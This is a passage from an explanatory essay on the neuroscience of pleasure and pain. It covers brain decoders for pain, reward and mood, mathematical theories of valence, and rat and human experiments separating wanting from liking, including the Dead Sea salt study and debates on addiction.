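In the last experiment, 21 people received remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller. The score fell by 53% at the highest concentration of the drug. The drop was similar whether or not people knew they were getting it.

The decoder did less well in later tests. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied it to 18 studies of 15 people each, some involving pain and others unpleasant emotions or demanding mental tasks. The decoder detected 73% of the painful cases and correctly ruled out 92% of the others. A harder test would be to compare pain with sensations that don't hurt but attract just as much attention. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* warns that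 such touches and sounds produce EEG and fMRI responses very similar to those produced by pain. Wager and colleagues reply that the fine pattern of activity within a region matters, not its overall level. The pattern distinguished painful heat from the ex-partner's photo even within single regions that respond to both pain and rejection, but that comparison does not answer the objection about touches and sounds.

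Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, built a decoder for the emotions that unpleasant photos cause. They fitted it to scans of 121 people, who rated how negative each photo made them feel from 1 to 5, and tested it on 61 others. In the new group, the decoder was 93.5% accurate at distinguishing scans for the highest rating from scans for the lowest. Using the average activity of the amygdala instead, which many researchers associate with negative emotion, gave 55% accuracy, no better than guessing.

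The group decoder also predicted people's ratings of single photos better than decoders fitted to each person's own scans (average correlation 0.66 versus 0.54). One person's data are so noisy that the pattern shared across the group predicts their ratings better, even though it ignores whatever is unusual about their brain.

When Chang and colleagues applied the decoder to 28 people in pain, it separated high from low pain only 60.7% of the time, which could be chance. They conclude that it does not respond to pain, but the average correlation between a person's scores and pain ratings was 0.64, so a weak response is still possible. This decoder's weights are almost uncorrelated with the pain decoder's. If burns and upsetting photos have nothing in common in the brain, no single score could measure how bad an experience is. Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific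 brain representations of negative affect*, looked for a shared component using unpleasant sounds, unpleasant images and two kinds of pain. They found one pattern common to all of these experiences and others specific to each kind. A brain-based measure of experienced utility would need the common pattern and would also have to cover pleasure.

### Pleasure and reward

Pleasure and pain can both be intense, so a decoder could track the intensity of feelings without distinguishing good from bad. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to separate intensity from valence (how good or bad a feeling is). They scanned 58 people while either chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, flowed into their mouths. Throughout the scan, participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.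 If positive numbers stand for pleasure, ratings of +40 and −40 have the same intensity but opposite valence.

The researchers fitted one decoder to intensity and another to valence, using seven regions that had predicted ratings of both chocolate and capsaicin. The two decoders used largely different voxels. Insula voxels mostly predicted intensity and vmPFC voxels mostly predicted valence, which fits the pooled studies of reward and punishment.

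In 62 new people, however, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.16 for intensity and 0.10 for valence, the part that a model of happiness needs most. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in ratings. Lee and colleagues accept that the effects are modest and say that they mainly aimed to locate the information, not to predict feelings as accurately as possible. Their task was also harder than Wager's, because the decoders had to follow changes over several minutes instead of distinguishing averages of many short bursts of heat.

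*A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (Kragel, Treadway and colleagues, 2023) used more varied pleasures, combining 28 studies with 494 people. Ten studies involved music, food pictures, erotic images, signs of a coming cash reward or social stimuli, and the other 18 involved experiences that were emotionally significant but not pleasant. In a new group of 24 people, a scan taken during a task with funny cartoon captions had an 82% chance of scoring higher on the signature than one taken during a similar task without humour. The figure for a pleasant drink against a neutral one was 80%, but with only 13 people this could be chance. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, lowered the score in a test with 19 people, as expected from animal experiments that link opioids to liking.

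Kragel and colleagues wanted a decoder that responded to liking but not to wanting. They therefore also tested it on experiments in which money made little difference to people's pleasure, and they report that it was specific to pleasure. But the pleasures in the data they used to fit the decoder included signs of a coming cash reward. Such signs may produce more wanting than liking, so the decoder's weights could still partly reflect wanting.

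Speer and colleagues (2023), in *A multivariate brain signature for reward*, built a decoder to distinguish winning from losing using brain activity. Their 39 volunteers pressed a button quickly to win €5 or avoid losing it. The decoder distinguished wins from losses with 92% accuracy, and did equally well with 12 people in another version of the game. Among 1,084 people playing a different gambling game, accuracy fell to 73%. The decoder also distinguished success from failure when no money was at stake. In the group of 12, it could not reliably distinguish wins from neutral results or large losses from small ones.

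The decoder gave similar scores to disgusting and neutral pictures. Speer and colleagues count this in its favour, because they wanted a measure of reward that did not respond to everything emotional. It would be a failure in a measure of experienced utility, since looking at something disgusting is worse than looking at something neutral. A high score can mean that someone has won money, but the decoder also gave positive scores to both pleasant and unpleasant facial expressions. The researchers suggest that its response to faces might reflect curiosity.

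### Mood from implanted electrodes

All these decoders detect reactions to something an experimenter has just done. Moods last longer and often have no obvious cause. *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* (Sani and colleagues, 2018) studied seven epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The electrodes recorded for several days, during which the patients occasionally filled in a mood questionnaire. The researchers built a separate decoder for each patient that could predict how that patient's mood varied. The most useful signals came mainly from limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and memory. According to USC Viterbi's *Researchers Decode Mood from Human Brain Signals* (2018), the work was part of a US military research programme to develop treatments for brain disorders.

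The decoders had few mood reports to learn from compared with the huge amount of brain data. Each decoder also depends on where one patient's electrodes were, so researchers can't test its weights on other people the way Wager's team did with pain.

A larger study, *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state and risky choice*, looked for patterns shared across patients. It used 3,494 recording sites in 30 patients, who rated their mood at intervals during a task. Fast activity in the vmPFC was higher when mood was good, and fast activity in part of the anterior insula was higher when mood was bad. The vmPFC activity also made people more willing to take risks, while the insula activity made them less willing. In the gambling scans, by contrast, insula activity rose with happiness ratings.

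Other researchers have worked with patients who have brain electrodes to treat severe depression. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding in patients with brain implants* describes decoders for eight such patients, who looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures. The decoders predict the type of picture, not the patient's feelings, so they could succeed even if a patient got no pleasure from the pleasant pictures. Freethink's *Researchers have developed a way to “decode” depression* reports that a team at Baylor College of Medicine related activity in particular brain regions to mood in three patients. The team hopes to measure the severity of depression more objectively and find the best places to stimulate.

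Tracking mood may not always require surgery. In *Tracking mood fluctuations with functional network patterns*, Mirchi, Betzel and colleagues (2018) analysed a year of fMRI scans from one person and found that the way activity in different brain regions rose and fell together changed with the person's daily mood.

### Defining pleasure by a formula

A decoder uses whichever pattern best fits people's ratings, and does not explain why that pattern should feel good or bad. Some theorists have instead proposed that pleasure is a particular mathematical property. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, start from the theory that the brain constantly tries to predict what its senses will detect. Free energy, F, measures how badly its predictions fit. They define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

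valence = −dF/dt.

If F falls from 10 to 6 over two seconds, valence is +2. While F stays at 6, valence is zero. If F then rises to 9 in one second, valence is −3. Joffily and Coricelli also use how fast valence changes to describe hope, fear, disappointment and relief. In their theory, feeling bad serves to make the brain learn faster when its predictions are getting worse.

The theory predicts that any stable situation will come to feel neutral once the brain can predict it. This would explain why people get used to a higher income, but not why severe pain keeps hurting after it becomes predictable. Surprise wins are also hard for the theory to explain. In the car-racing experiment, the equations fitted to people's ratings gave a win by a car with a 20% chance a larger positive effect on happiness than a win by a car with an 80% chance. If free energy is just a measure of surprise, the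 less likely win should feel worse because it is more surprising.

Defenders can reply that the brain has deeper expectations, such as being safe, well fed and successful, and that pain violates these however long it lasts. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* describes positive valence as a move to a "more expected/valued state". But if "expected" can mean "valued", the theory already assumes that some states are better than others, which is what it was meant to explain. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the brain's expectations without using people's preferences. *What is mood?* describes a related theory in which people feel better when they are more confident about the consequences of their actions. This theory may be easier to test, because experimenters can vary how much control people have.

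Michael Edward Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, a non-profit that studies consciousness, proposed a different property in 2016. In his symmetry theory of valence, he assumes that some mathematical object could represent everything about an experience, and hypothesizes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience is. A symmetry is a change that leaves something looking the same. A square has eight, counting rotations, reflections and leaving it alone, while an irregular four-sided shape has only one, which is leaving it alone.

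Nobody knows how to construct such an object from brain data, so the institute has proposed an indirect test. Researchers can describe brain activity as a combination of waves, much as a chord is a combination of notes. The institute predicts that these waves will be more consonant, or harmonious, when people feel good and more dissonant when they feel bad. It also predicts that this pattern will hold for every kind of pleasure, and that making the waves more consonant will make people feel better.

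The evidence so far consists mostly of suggestive examples rather than controlled comparisons with people's ratings. When Johnson posted an introduction to the theory on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, critics objected that its terms were too vague to test and that he had offered little evidence. Brain activity is also very regular during deep sleep and many seizures, though neither is usually blissful. Supporters can answer that regular brain activity differs from a symmetrical experience, but this weakens the case for using brain waves to test the theory.

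Researchers could test both theories on scans like those of people tasting chocolate and capsaicin, by calculating the quantity each theory proposes and checking whether it tracks the people's ratings. Even if researchers derived a formula without using ratings, they would need ratings to show that it measures pleasure.

### When the decoder and the person disagree

Pain can occur without a visible injury, so doctors have long treated the patient's own report as the standard, as Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) note in *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*. But reports contain errors, and a decoder learns from them. Suppose that each rating is

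rating = f + b + e,

where f is the person's actual feeling, b is a bias that most people share and e is an error that varies at random. When researchers fit a decoder to many ratings, the random errors largely cancel out, so its score could be closer to the feeling than a single careless answer is. The shared bias does not cancel out. If people exaggerate how much photos of suffering upset them because they think they ought to be upset, the decoder will learn to predict the exaggerated ratings. Testing it on new people will not reveal the problem, because they exaggerate too.

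The main argument for believing the person over the decoder is that researchers accepted the decoder only because it agreed with people's reports. The decoder may also miss real differences in feeling. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* compared people who gave very different pain ratings to the same heat. The scans could detect a one-degree change in the heat applied to the same person, but they did not show who found the heat more painful, even with Wager's decoder. The people who gave low ratings might just have used the scale differently, but the scans provided no evidence of that either.

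People can also make the same heat hurt more or less by changing how they think about it. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain* found that this works through a different brain pathway from the heat itself, one that Wager's decoder does not measure. Someone who has learned to control their pain may therefore report relief while their decoder score stays the same, and it would be odd to conclude that they are still in just as much pain. Expectations can affect the score, though. In *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation*, negative expectations about hot sauce made people enjoy it less and increased activity in the pain decoder's network.

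However, people sometimes have reasons to hide or exaggerate pain, and they can misremember it, as the cold-water experiment showed. Some evidence for the pain decoder also does not depend on reports. Its score fell as the concentration of remifentanil rose, even in people who had been told they were not receiving the drug. Thermometers are a precedent for trusting an instrument over a report. People first judged them by whether they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, but now trust a thermometer over a hand that has just been in cold water. They came to do so because different kinds of thermometer agreed with one another and the readings fitted simple physical laws.

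Measures of pain do not yet agree in this way. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing pain decoders could not predict how much pain people showed on their faces. The researchers had to build a new decoder, and its pattern overlapped little or not at all with the earlier ones. Ratings and facial expressions are both signs of pain, but a decoder fitted to one may measure the other poorly.

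How much weight a scan should carry against a patient's report also depends on how often patients tell the truth. Suppose that 100 patients say they are in pain and 90 of them really are. If the decoder detects 73% of real pain and correctly rules out 92% of other cases, as in the 18 studies, it will miss about 24 of the 90 and correctly rule out about 9 of the other 10. About 24 of the 33 patients whose scans show no pain would therefore be in pain, so believing the scan over the patient would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The real error rate could be higher. Wager and colleagues warn that decoders may be less accurate in patients than in healthy volunteers, and might not detect pain that has an unusual basis in the brain.

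Patients who cannot speak give no report that a decoder's score could overrule, so even an imperfect score might help. But without ratings from these patients, researchers would have to check the decoder against other signs of pain, such as facial expressions, which Wager's decoder does not predict.

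## Experiments that separate wanting from liking

People usually want the things they enjoy, so a brain signal that rises with one tends to rise with the other. The pleasure decoder built by Kragel and colleagues may therefore partly reflect wanting. To separate the two, researchers can change something in the brain and see whether wanting and liking both change.

Liking here means the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward. Wanting, which researchers also call incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, such as the smell of coffee. Much of the evidence comes from rats, and much of that from the psychologist Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan.

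### Measuring liking and wanting in rats

A rat cannot rate its food, but it reacts visibly to tastes. Sweet tastes make it stick out its tongue and lick its paws, while bitter ones make it gape, rub its chin and flail its forelimbs. Human babies, monkeys and apes react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) describe how they score these reactions. A tube carries a millilitre of solution into the rat's mouth over a minute, so the rat tastes it whether or not it would have chosen to drink. A camera films the rat's face in a mirror under a transparent floor, and the researchers count the reactions in slow motion. They count each gape once but count continuous licking in blocks of two or five seconds, so that the most common movements don't dominate the score.

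To measure wanting, researchers record whether a rat approaches the food or its cue, how hard it works for the food and how much it eats. They count eating as wanting rather than liking because it can increase when liking reactions do not. For example, an electric current in the lateral hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps control appetite, makes rats eat avidly without increasing their liking reactions. If anything, they show more disgust at pleasant tastes. Morphine increases both eating and liking reactions.

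The reactions don't show what a rat consciously feels, or whether it feels anything, so Berridge's group puts "liking" in quotation marks. The brainstem alone can produce these reactions, but in an intact rat they are more than a fixed reflex, because they change when the rat learns that a taste makes it ill. This change doesn't occur when the brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain.

### Taking dopamine away and adding it

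In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and other rewards. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine seemed to confirm this. They can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve next to a full bowl unless someone feeds them, as an animal that no longer enjoyed food might.

Berridge and Terry Robinson checked whether the enjoyment had gone. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons and 10 others with a harmless solution. They kept the injured rats alive with a feeding tube. Of the injured rats, they used data only from the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. These 12 had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the largest part of the striatum, and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Three had lost more than 99% in both.

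Although the 12 rats would have starved rather than eat, they made about as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and made more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight that had lost over 98% of their neostriatal dopamine made more than healthy rats, with an average score of 5.9 against 3.3.

One objection was that the injury might have disconnected the face from the forebrain, so that the rats' facial reactions were only brainstem reflexes. To test this, the researchers paired a pleasant taste with a drug that makes rats ill. The injured rats learned to react to that taste with disgust, as healthy rats do, and this learning requires the forebrain. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that increases liking reactions in healthy rats, increased them in the injured rats too.

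Three rats are too few to rule out a modest loss of pleasure when almost no dopamine remains, but drug experiments support the same conclusion. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make rats work less for food without reducing their liking reactions. Another laboratory had reported that one of these drugs, pimozide, gradually reduced liking if a taste lasted more than a few minutes. The key evidence did not replicate when the two laboratories re-examined the question together.

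Extra dopamine increases wanting but not liking. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice that clear dopamine slowly and so have about 70% more of it between their neurons. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice set off sooner than normal mice, paused less and were harder to distract. Their liking reactions to sugar were no stronger.

### Small regions where opioids increase liking

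If dopamine does not produce liking, some other process in the brain must. Peciña and Berridge (2005) injected rats with tiny amounts of a drug that activates opioid receptors, the receptors morphine acts on. They injected it at different points in the medial shell, an outer part of the nucleus accumbens, and measured how much the rats ate and how they reacted to sugar. Injections throughout the medial shell increased eating, but only those within about one cubic millimetre near the front increased liking reactions. They called this area a hedonic hotspot.

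The ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, contains another hotspot. Kyle Smith and Berridge (2007) found that injecting an opioid drug into either hotspot increased liking reactions, but only if opioid receptors in the other were not blocked. The accumbens injection made rats eat more whether or not the pallidum's receptors were blocked. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson therefore describe the brain systems for liking as smaller and more fragile than those for wanting.

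In 2011 Smith, Berridge and Wayne Aldridge compared the effects of opioid and dopamine drugs on rats that had learned that a series of cues led to sugar. A dopamine-stimulating drug in the nucleus accumbens made neurons in the ventral pallidum respond more to the last cue before the sugar, but did not affect liking. An opioid drug increased both the response to that cue and the liking reactions to the sugar. The dopamine result is the clearest evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes, because the opioid drug raised both. The findings also complicate brain scanning, since the average activity of the whole nucleus accumbens would mix the hotspot with surrounding tissue where opioids increase only eating.

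### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In these experiments wanting changed because of an injury, a mutation or a drug in the brain. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a bodily need instead. They tested whether a rat can suddenly want something that it has only ever found disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who worked on dopamine loss.)

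Researchers first taught 12 rats what each of three levers predicted. When the salt lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube then squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press the levers. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

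After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs overnight that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the levers appeared again, but no salt or sugar followed. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

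The researchers did not let the rats taste the salt again until later that day. Liking reactions to it were about 40 times as frequent as on any previous day, but the taste did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever.

Temporal-difference learning, the step-by-step method behind the usual formula for reward prediction errors, cannot produce this result. It gives the lever a negative value during training and changes that value only after new experience. The value would still be negative on the first trial of the test, then rise towards zero, but never above it, as the expected salt kept failing to arrive. The rats must instead have remembered that the lever meant saltiness and combined this memory with their current need for salt.

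The experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure, because the rats had no pleasant memory of the salt, but it does not separate wanting from present liking. More than 80% of the rats made liking reactions to the lever before they had tasted any salt while short of it. In a separate group of rats, the researchers measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. When rats short of salt saw the lever, the protein rose most in the front half of the medial shell, which contains the hotspot, reaching about 18 times its normal level there. Wanting and liking changed together, as they normally do with hunger and thirst.

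### Formulas for a sudden change in value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes, based on earlier salt experiments. Their model keeps the value V that the animal has learned for a cue and adjusts it by a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body. κ is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, above 1 if the animal now needs the reward more, and between 0 and 1 if it needs it less. For a cue that comes just before the reward, there are two versions:

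wanting = κ·V

wanting = V + log κ

In their illustration, the cue for intense salt has a learned value of −1.3. The table shows what each version gives.

| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1.3) | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
| 3.7 | −4.81 | +0.01 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.31 |

Multiplying the cue's negative value by a positive κ keeps it negative, so a greater need for salt only makes the cue more repulsive. Adding log κ instead makes the cue attractive once log κ exceeds 1.3, or κ exceeds e^1.3 (about 3.7). The logarithm here is natural, since in base 10 κ would have to exceed about 20, and Zhang and colleagues show the reversal in an illustration where κ goes no higher than 5.

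Zhang and colleagues could have made multiplication work by letting κ be negative, but that would reverse the order of an animal's preferences. Suppose three foods are worth 3, 2 and 1 to an animal that then falls ill after eating. Multiplying these values by −1 gives −3, −2 and −1, so its favourite food becomes the one it hates most. Subtracting 4 gives −1, −2 and −3, so the favourite is still the least bad, which the researchers think is more realistic. They use multiplication when a reward becomes more or less attractive without changing from bad to good.

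In one such experiment, rats learned that a first cue led to a second, which led straight to sugar. If the sugar is worth r and d is the discount factor, the model gives the first cue a value of d·r and the second a value of κ·r. With r = 10 and d = 0.9, the cues are worth 9 and 10 when κ is 1. If amphetamine, which raises dopamine, doubles κ, they are worth 9 and 20. As the model predicts, amphetamine mainly increased the response of neurons in the ventral pallidum to the second cue. It did not increase their response to the sugar itself, which it should have done if it made the sugar more pleasant. A course of large doses that ended a month before the test had a similar effect.

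The model's main weakness is that κ is hard to determine. Unless researchers can measure it independently, the additive version can fit any reversal from bad to good, because some value of κ will always be large enough.

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, replace κ with a quantity that someone could in principle measure. In their model of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, motivation m is the desired level of a resource minus the current level. The utility of receiving an amount r is approximately

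U = m·r.

If a rat's ideal salt level is 10 and its current level is 6, m is 4 and one unit of salt is worth about 4. If its current level is 12, m is −2 and the same unit is worth about −2. The rat learns how much salt a cue predicts, not how good the salt is, so a cue that predicts 1.3 units is worth −1.3 when m is −1 and 2.6 when m is 2. Multiplication can still explain the reversal, as long as the negative sign comes from the body's need and not from the remembered amount of salt.

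The two models make different predictions about salt solutions of different strengths. If a shortage adds the same log κ to every salt cue, the cue for the weakest and least disgusting solution should still be the most attractive. In the 2020 model, a rat short of salt should prefer the cue for the strongest solution, unless that much salt would take it far past its ideal level. An experiment with two salt levers could test this.

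Van Swieten and Bogacz designed their model to explain dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. Animals that had learned a salt cue while short of salt showed a dopamine response to the cue, but only if they were still short of salt when tested. Animals that had learned the cue with normal salt levels and later became short of salt responded to the salt and not to the cue, as if they had not learned it. In the model, this is because need also controls the speed of learning, which is proportional to m². The model sets m to 0.2 near balance and 2 in shortage, so learning is 100 times slower near balance. But the Dead Sea rats learned well with normal salt levels. The model can explain both results only if the repeated squirts of strong salt water had given those rats clearly more salt than they needed.

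Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain for clues about how to control future AI, offers an explanation without equations in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part with innate responses, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. On both days, the learning part makes the same prediction, that salt is about to arrive. The innate part responds to this prediction with aversion if the body has enough salt and with attraction if it doesn't.

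Byrnes also tries to explain why rats sometimes fail to adjust when their needs change. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty but not hungry, they did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that predictions of a taste or a bodily effect fade quickly with delay and distraction. In the Dead Sea experiment the salt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

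Balleine's early work on food supports this. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever after eating their fill, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Only this last step changed with their hunger, although the smell of food near the flap might also explain that. Byrnes's account improves on the κ model by specifying when a sudden change should occur. It implies that the salt lever would become less attractive if several seconds passed between the lever and the salt during training.

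### Dopamine and opioid drugs in people

Some human evidence fits the findings from rats. Robinson and Berridge (2024) report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards but not how much they say they like them. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about rewards. Some patients who take dopamine drugs for the disease develop an addiction-like syndrome, as might happen if extra dopamine increases wanting.

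Other studies suggest that dopamine affects pleasure as well. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2015) gave people levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or a placebo, and had them choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts while rating their momentary happiness. On levodopa, people gambled more when they could win money but not when they could only lose it. A general pull towards possible gains explained the extra gambling better than a change in how people valued risk. This looks like an increase in wanting, but levodopa also made people happier after some rewards.

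This result is relevant to the happiness equation because the earlier brain scans could not show whether the striatum's response to wins affects happiness or only accompanies it. It is weaker evidence about liking, because a happiness rating after a win may reflect surprise or hopes for the next gamble as well as pleasure in the money.

Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found a broader effect with music. Each of their 27 participants listened to music in three sessions, once after taking levodopa, once after a placebo and once after risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both participants' pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, which the researchers measured by how much money participants would spend on it. Risperidone reduced both.

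Changing dopamine affects ratings of music but not of food. People who hold that wanting and liking are fully separate could argue that music ratings mix pleasure with a desire to hear more, but this leaves it unclear why food ratings do not show the same effect. The difference may lie in the reward, because much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating what will follow, whereas sugar tastes sweet at once. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, but serotonin is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because levodopa had the opposite effect to risperidone.

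Alexander Soutschek and colleagues (2021) gave people naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors. Naltrexone reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them, while amisulpride had no robust effect on either. If opioids controlled liking and dopamine controlled wanting, naltrexone should have reduced liking and amisulpride should have reduced wanting. A role for opioids in wanting is consistent with the finding that rats ate more after opioid injections throughout the medial shell.

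| Treatment | Reward | Effect on wanting | Effect on pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs or diets that lower dopamine | Food and addictive drugs | Fell | None |
| Levodopa | Money | More gambles on gains | Happier after some rewards |
| Levodopa | Music | Rose | Rose |
| Risperidone | Music | Fell | Fell |
| Naltrexone | Various goods | Fell | None |
| Amisulpride | Various goods | None | None |

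These studies used different doses and measures of pleasure, so the table cannot show whether the type of reward explains their different results. Wanting changed in most rows, and pleasure changed in only some of those. This supports the view that wanting and pleasure are partly separate processes, but it does not show that dopamine never affects pleasure in people.

### Addiction and the dispute over opioids

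In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that addiction is a disorder of wanting. According to their incentive-sensitization theory, repeated but intermittent drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people more reactive, sometimes for years. Cues such as a syringe or a familiar bar then produce surges of wanting, even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before. In the κ model, the drug cue has a high κ while the pleasure of the drug stays the same or declines.

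The main rival theory is that addicted people take drugs to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. They cite a study of cocaine users who had fairly mild symptoms after stopping and no lasting disruption of mood over 28 days. They do not claim to explain all drug use. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who misuse drugs in their teens or twenties later stop on their own.

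Experiments with very low doses provide striking evidence that people can want a drug without enjoying it. Marian Fischman and colleagues let cocaine users press one button for a weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they had pressed them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they said had no effect. A faint pleasure that people failed to notice or report could also explain these choices, so the results are stronger evidence against conscious enjoyment than against any pleasure reaction.

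Researchers disagree about whether the incentive-sensitization theory covers opioids such as heroin. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) replies to critics who argue that it applies only to stimulants such as cocaine. David Nutt and colleagues cite scans that estimate dopamine release using a radioactive tracer, which competes with dopamine for receptors. In people with a heroin addiction, a 50-milligram dose produced euphoria but no detectable dopamine release. Aldo Badiani and colleagues add that both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places, which suggests that the two drugs are rewarding in different ways.

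Robinson and Berridge accept the difference in settings but argue that it concerns where people use drugs, not why some of them become addicted. They also think the scans could have missed a rise in dopamine. The people scanned had used heroin for about ten years, were on methadone and had taken their last dose only 24 hours earlier, when tolerance can hide sensitization. In former opioid users who were not dependent, morphine reduced the tracer's binding by 8–9%. That could reflect a large rise in dopamine, because dopamine may have to rise about fivefold to reduce binding by 10%.

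The heroin scans challenge the sensitization theory of addiction more than the distinction between wanting and liking. If people can feel euphoric without a detectable rise in dopamine, dopamine is probably not what makes heroin pleasant. In the morphine study, people with a larger dopamine response reported less of a high. But if heroin does not raise dopamine, it is hard to see how it could sensitize dopamine systems. Scanning the same people again after several weeks without opioids would be a fairer test of the theory, because tolerance would have faded and any sensitization should be visible.

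### How often wanting and liking diverge

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who studies reward in monkeys and people, thinks supporters of the distinction make too much of unusual cases. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that wanting normally follows the value of a reward, and that the two separate mostly when something interferes with dopamine.

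Most of the evidence is about food, and in the following cases wanting and liking change together. When a monkey is hungry, neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex respond to the taste or sight of a food, and they stop responding once it has eaten its fill of that food. As people eat one food until they are full, activity in this region and their ratings of the food's pleasantness both fall to about zero. If a different food then arrives unexpectedly, they find it pleasant and eat more of it.

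The Dead Sea rats fit this view well, because their liking of salt changed along with their wanting. But interference with dopamine isn't rare, since many people take addictive drugs or medicines for Parkinson's disease. There are also signs that wanting and liking diverge slightly in healthy people. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge review, researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice. The faces affected how much people wanted a drink, but they noticed no change in their feelings.

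If wanting and liking usually move together, a brain scan may fail to distinguish them. Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, tried to separate them by timing. They scanned 23 people who saw food pictures in coloured frames. One colour meant they could have a sip of orange juice, which they accepted or declined by pressing a button after the picture. Four people accepted every time, so the researchers compared accepted and declined offers in the other 19.

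While people looked at the picture, activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the vmPFC was higher before they accepted than before they declined. When the juice arrived, only the vmPFC clearly responded more than on trials without juice. Sambuco and Versace interpret the early accumbens response as wanting and the later vmPFC response as liking.

But the researchers never asked people how much they enjoyed the juice, and they acknowledge that their interpretation relies on other studies that link the vmPFC to pleasure. They compared trials in which people received juice with trials in which they received nothing, so the later response could also reflect the sensation of liquid or the satisfaction of getting what they had chosen. Ratings of each sip would show whether vmPFC activity rose with enjoyment. The vmPFC also responded before the juice came, so its activity alone would not show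 whether someone was wanting or liking.

### One utility function for two quantities

A small example shows what happens when someone fits a single utility function to choices that depend on wanting. Each evening, Ana either plays a game on her phone or calls a friend. The game gives her 4 units of pleasure and the call gives her 5. A notification from the game arrives before she decides and multiplies its pull by 1.5, without making it more fun. Her wanting is then 6 for the game and 5 for the call. If her choices follow the usual formula, she plays the game with probability

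P(game) = e^6 / (e^6 + e^5) = 73%.

An economist who sees only these choices will correctly infer that the game's decision utility is 1 unit higher than the call's. But the call's experienced utility is 1 unit higher than the game's, so the choices give the wrong ranking of how much Ana enjoys each. Over 100 evenings she gets about 73 × 4 + 27 × 5 = 427 units of pleasure, compared with 500 if she had called her friend every time. More choice data would only make the economist more confident in the wrong ranking, and so would a brain decoder trained to predict her choices.

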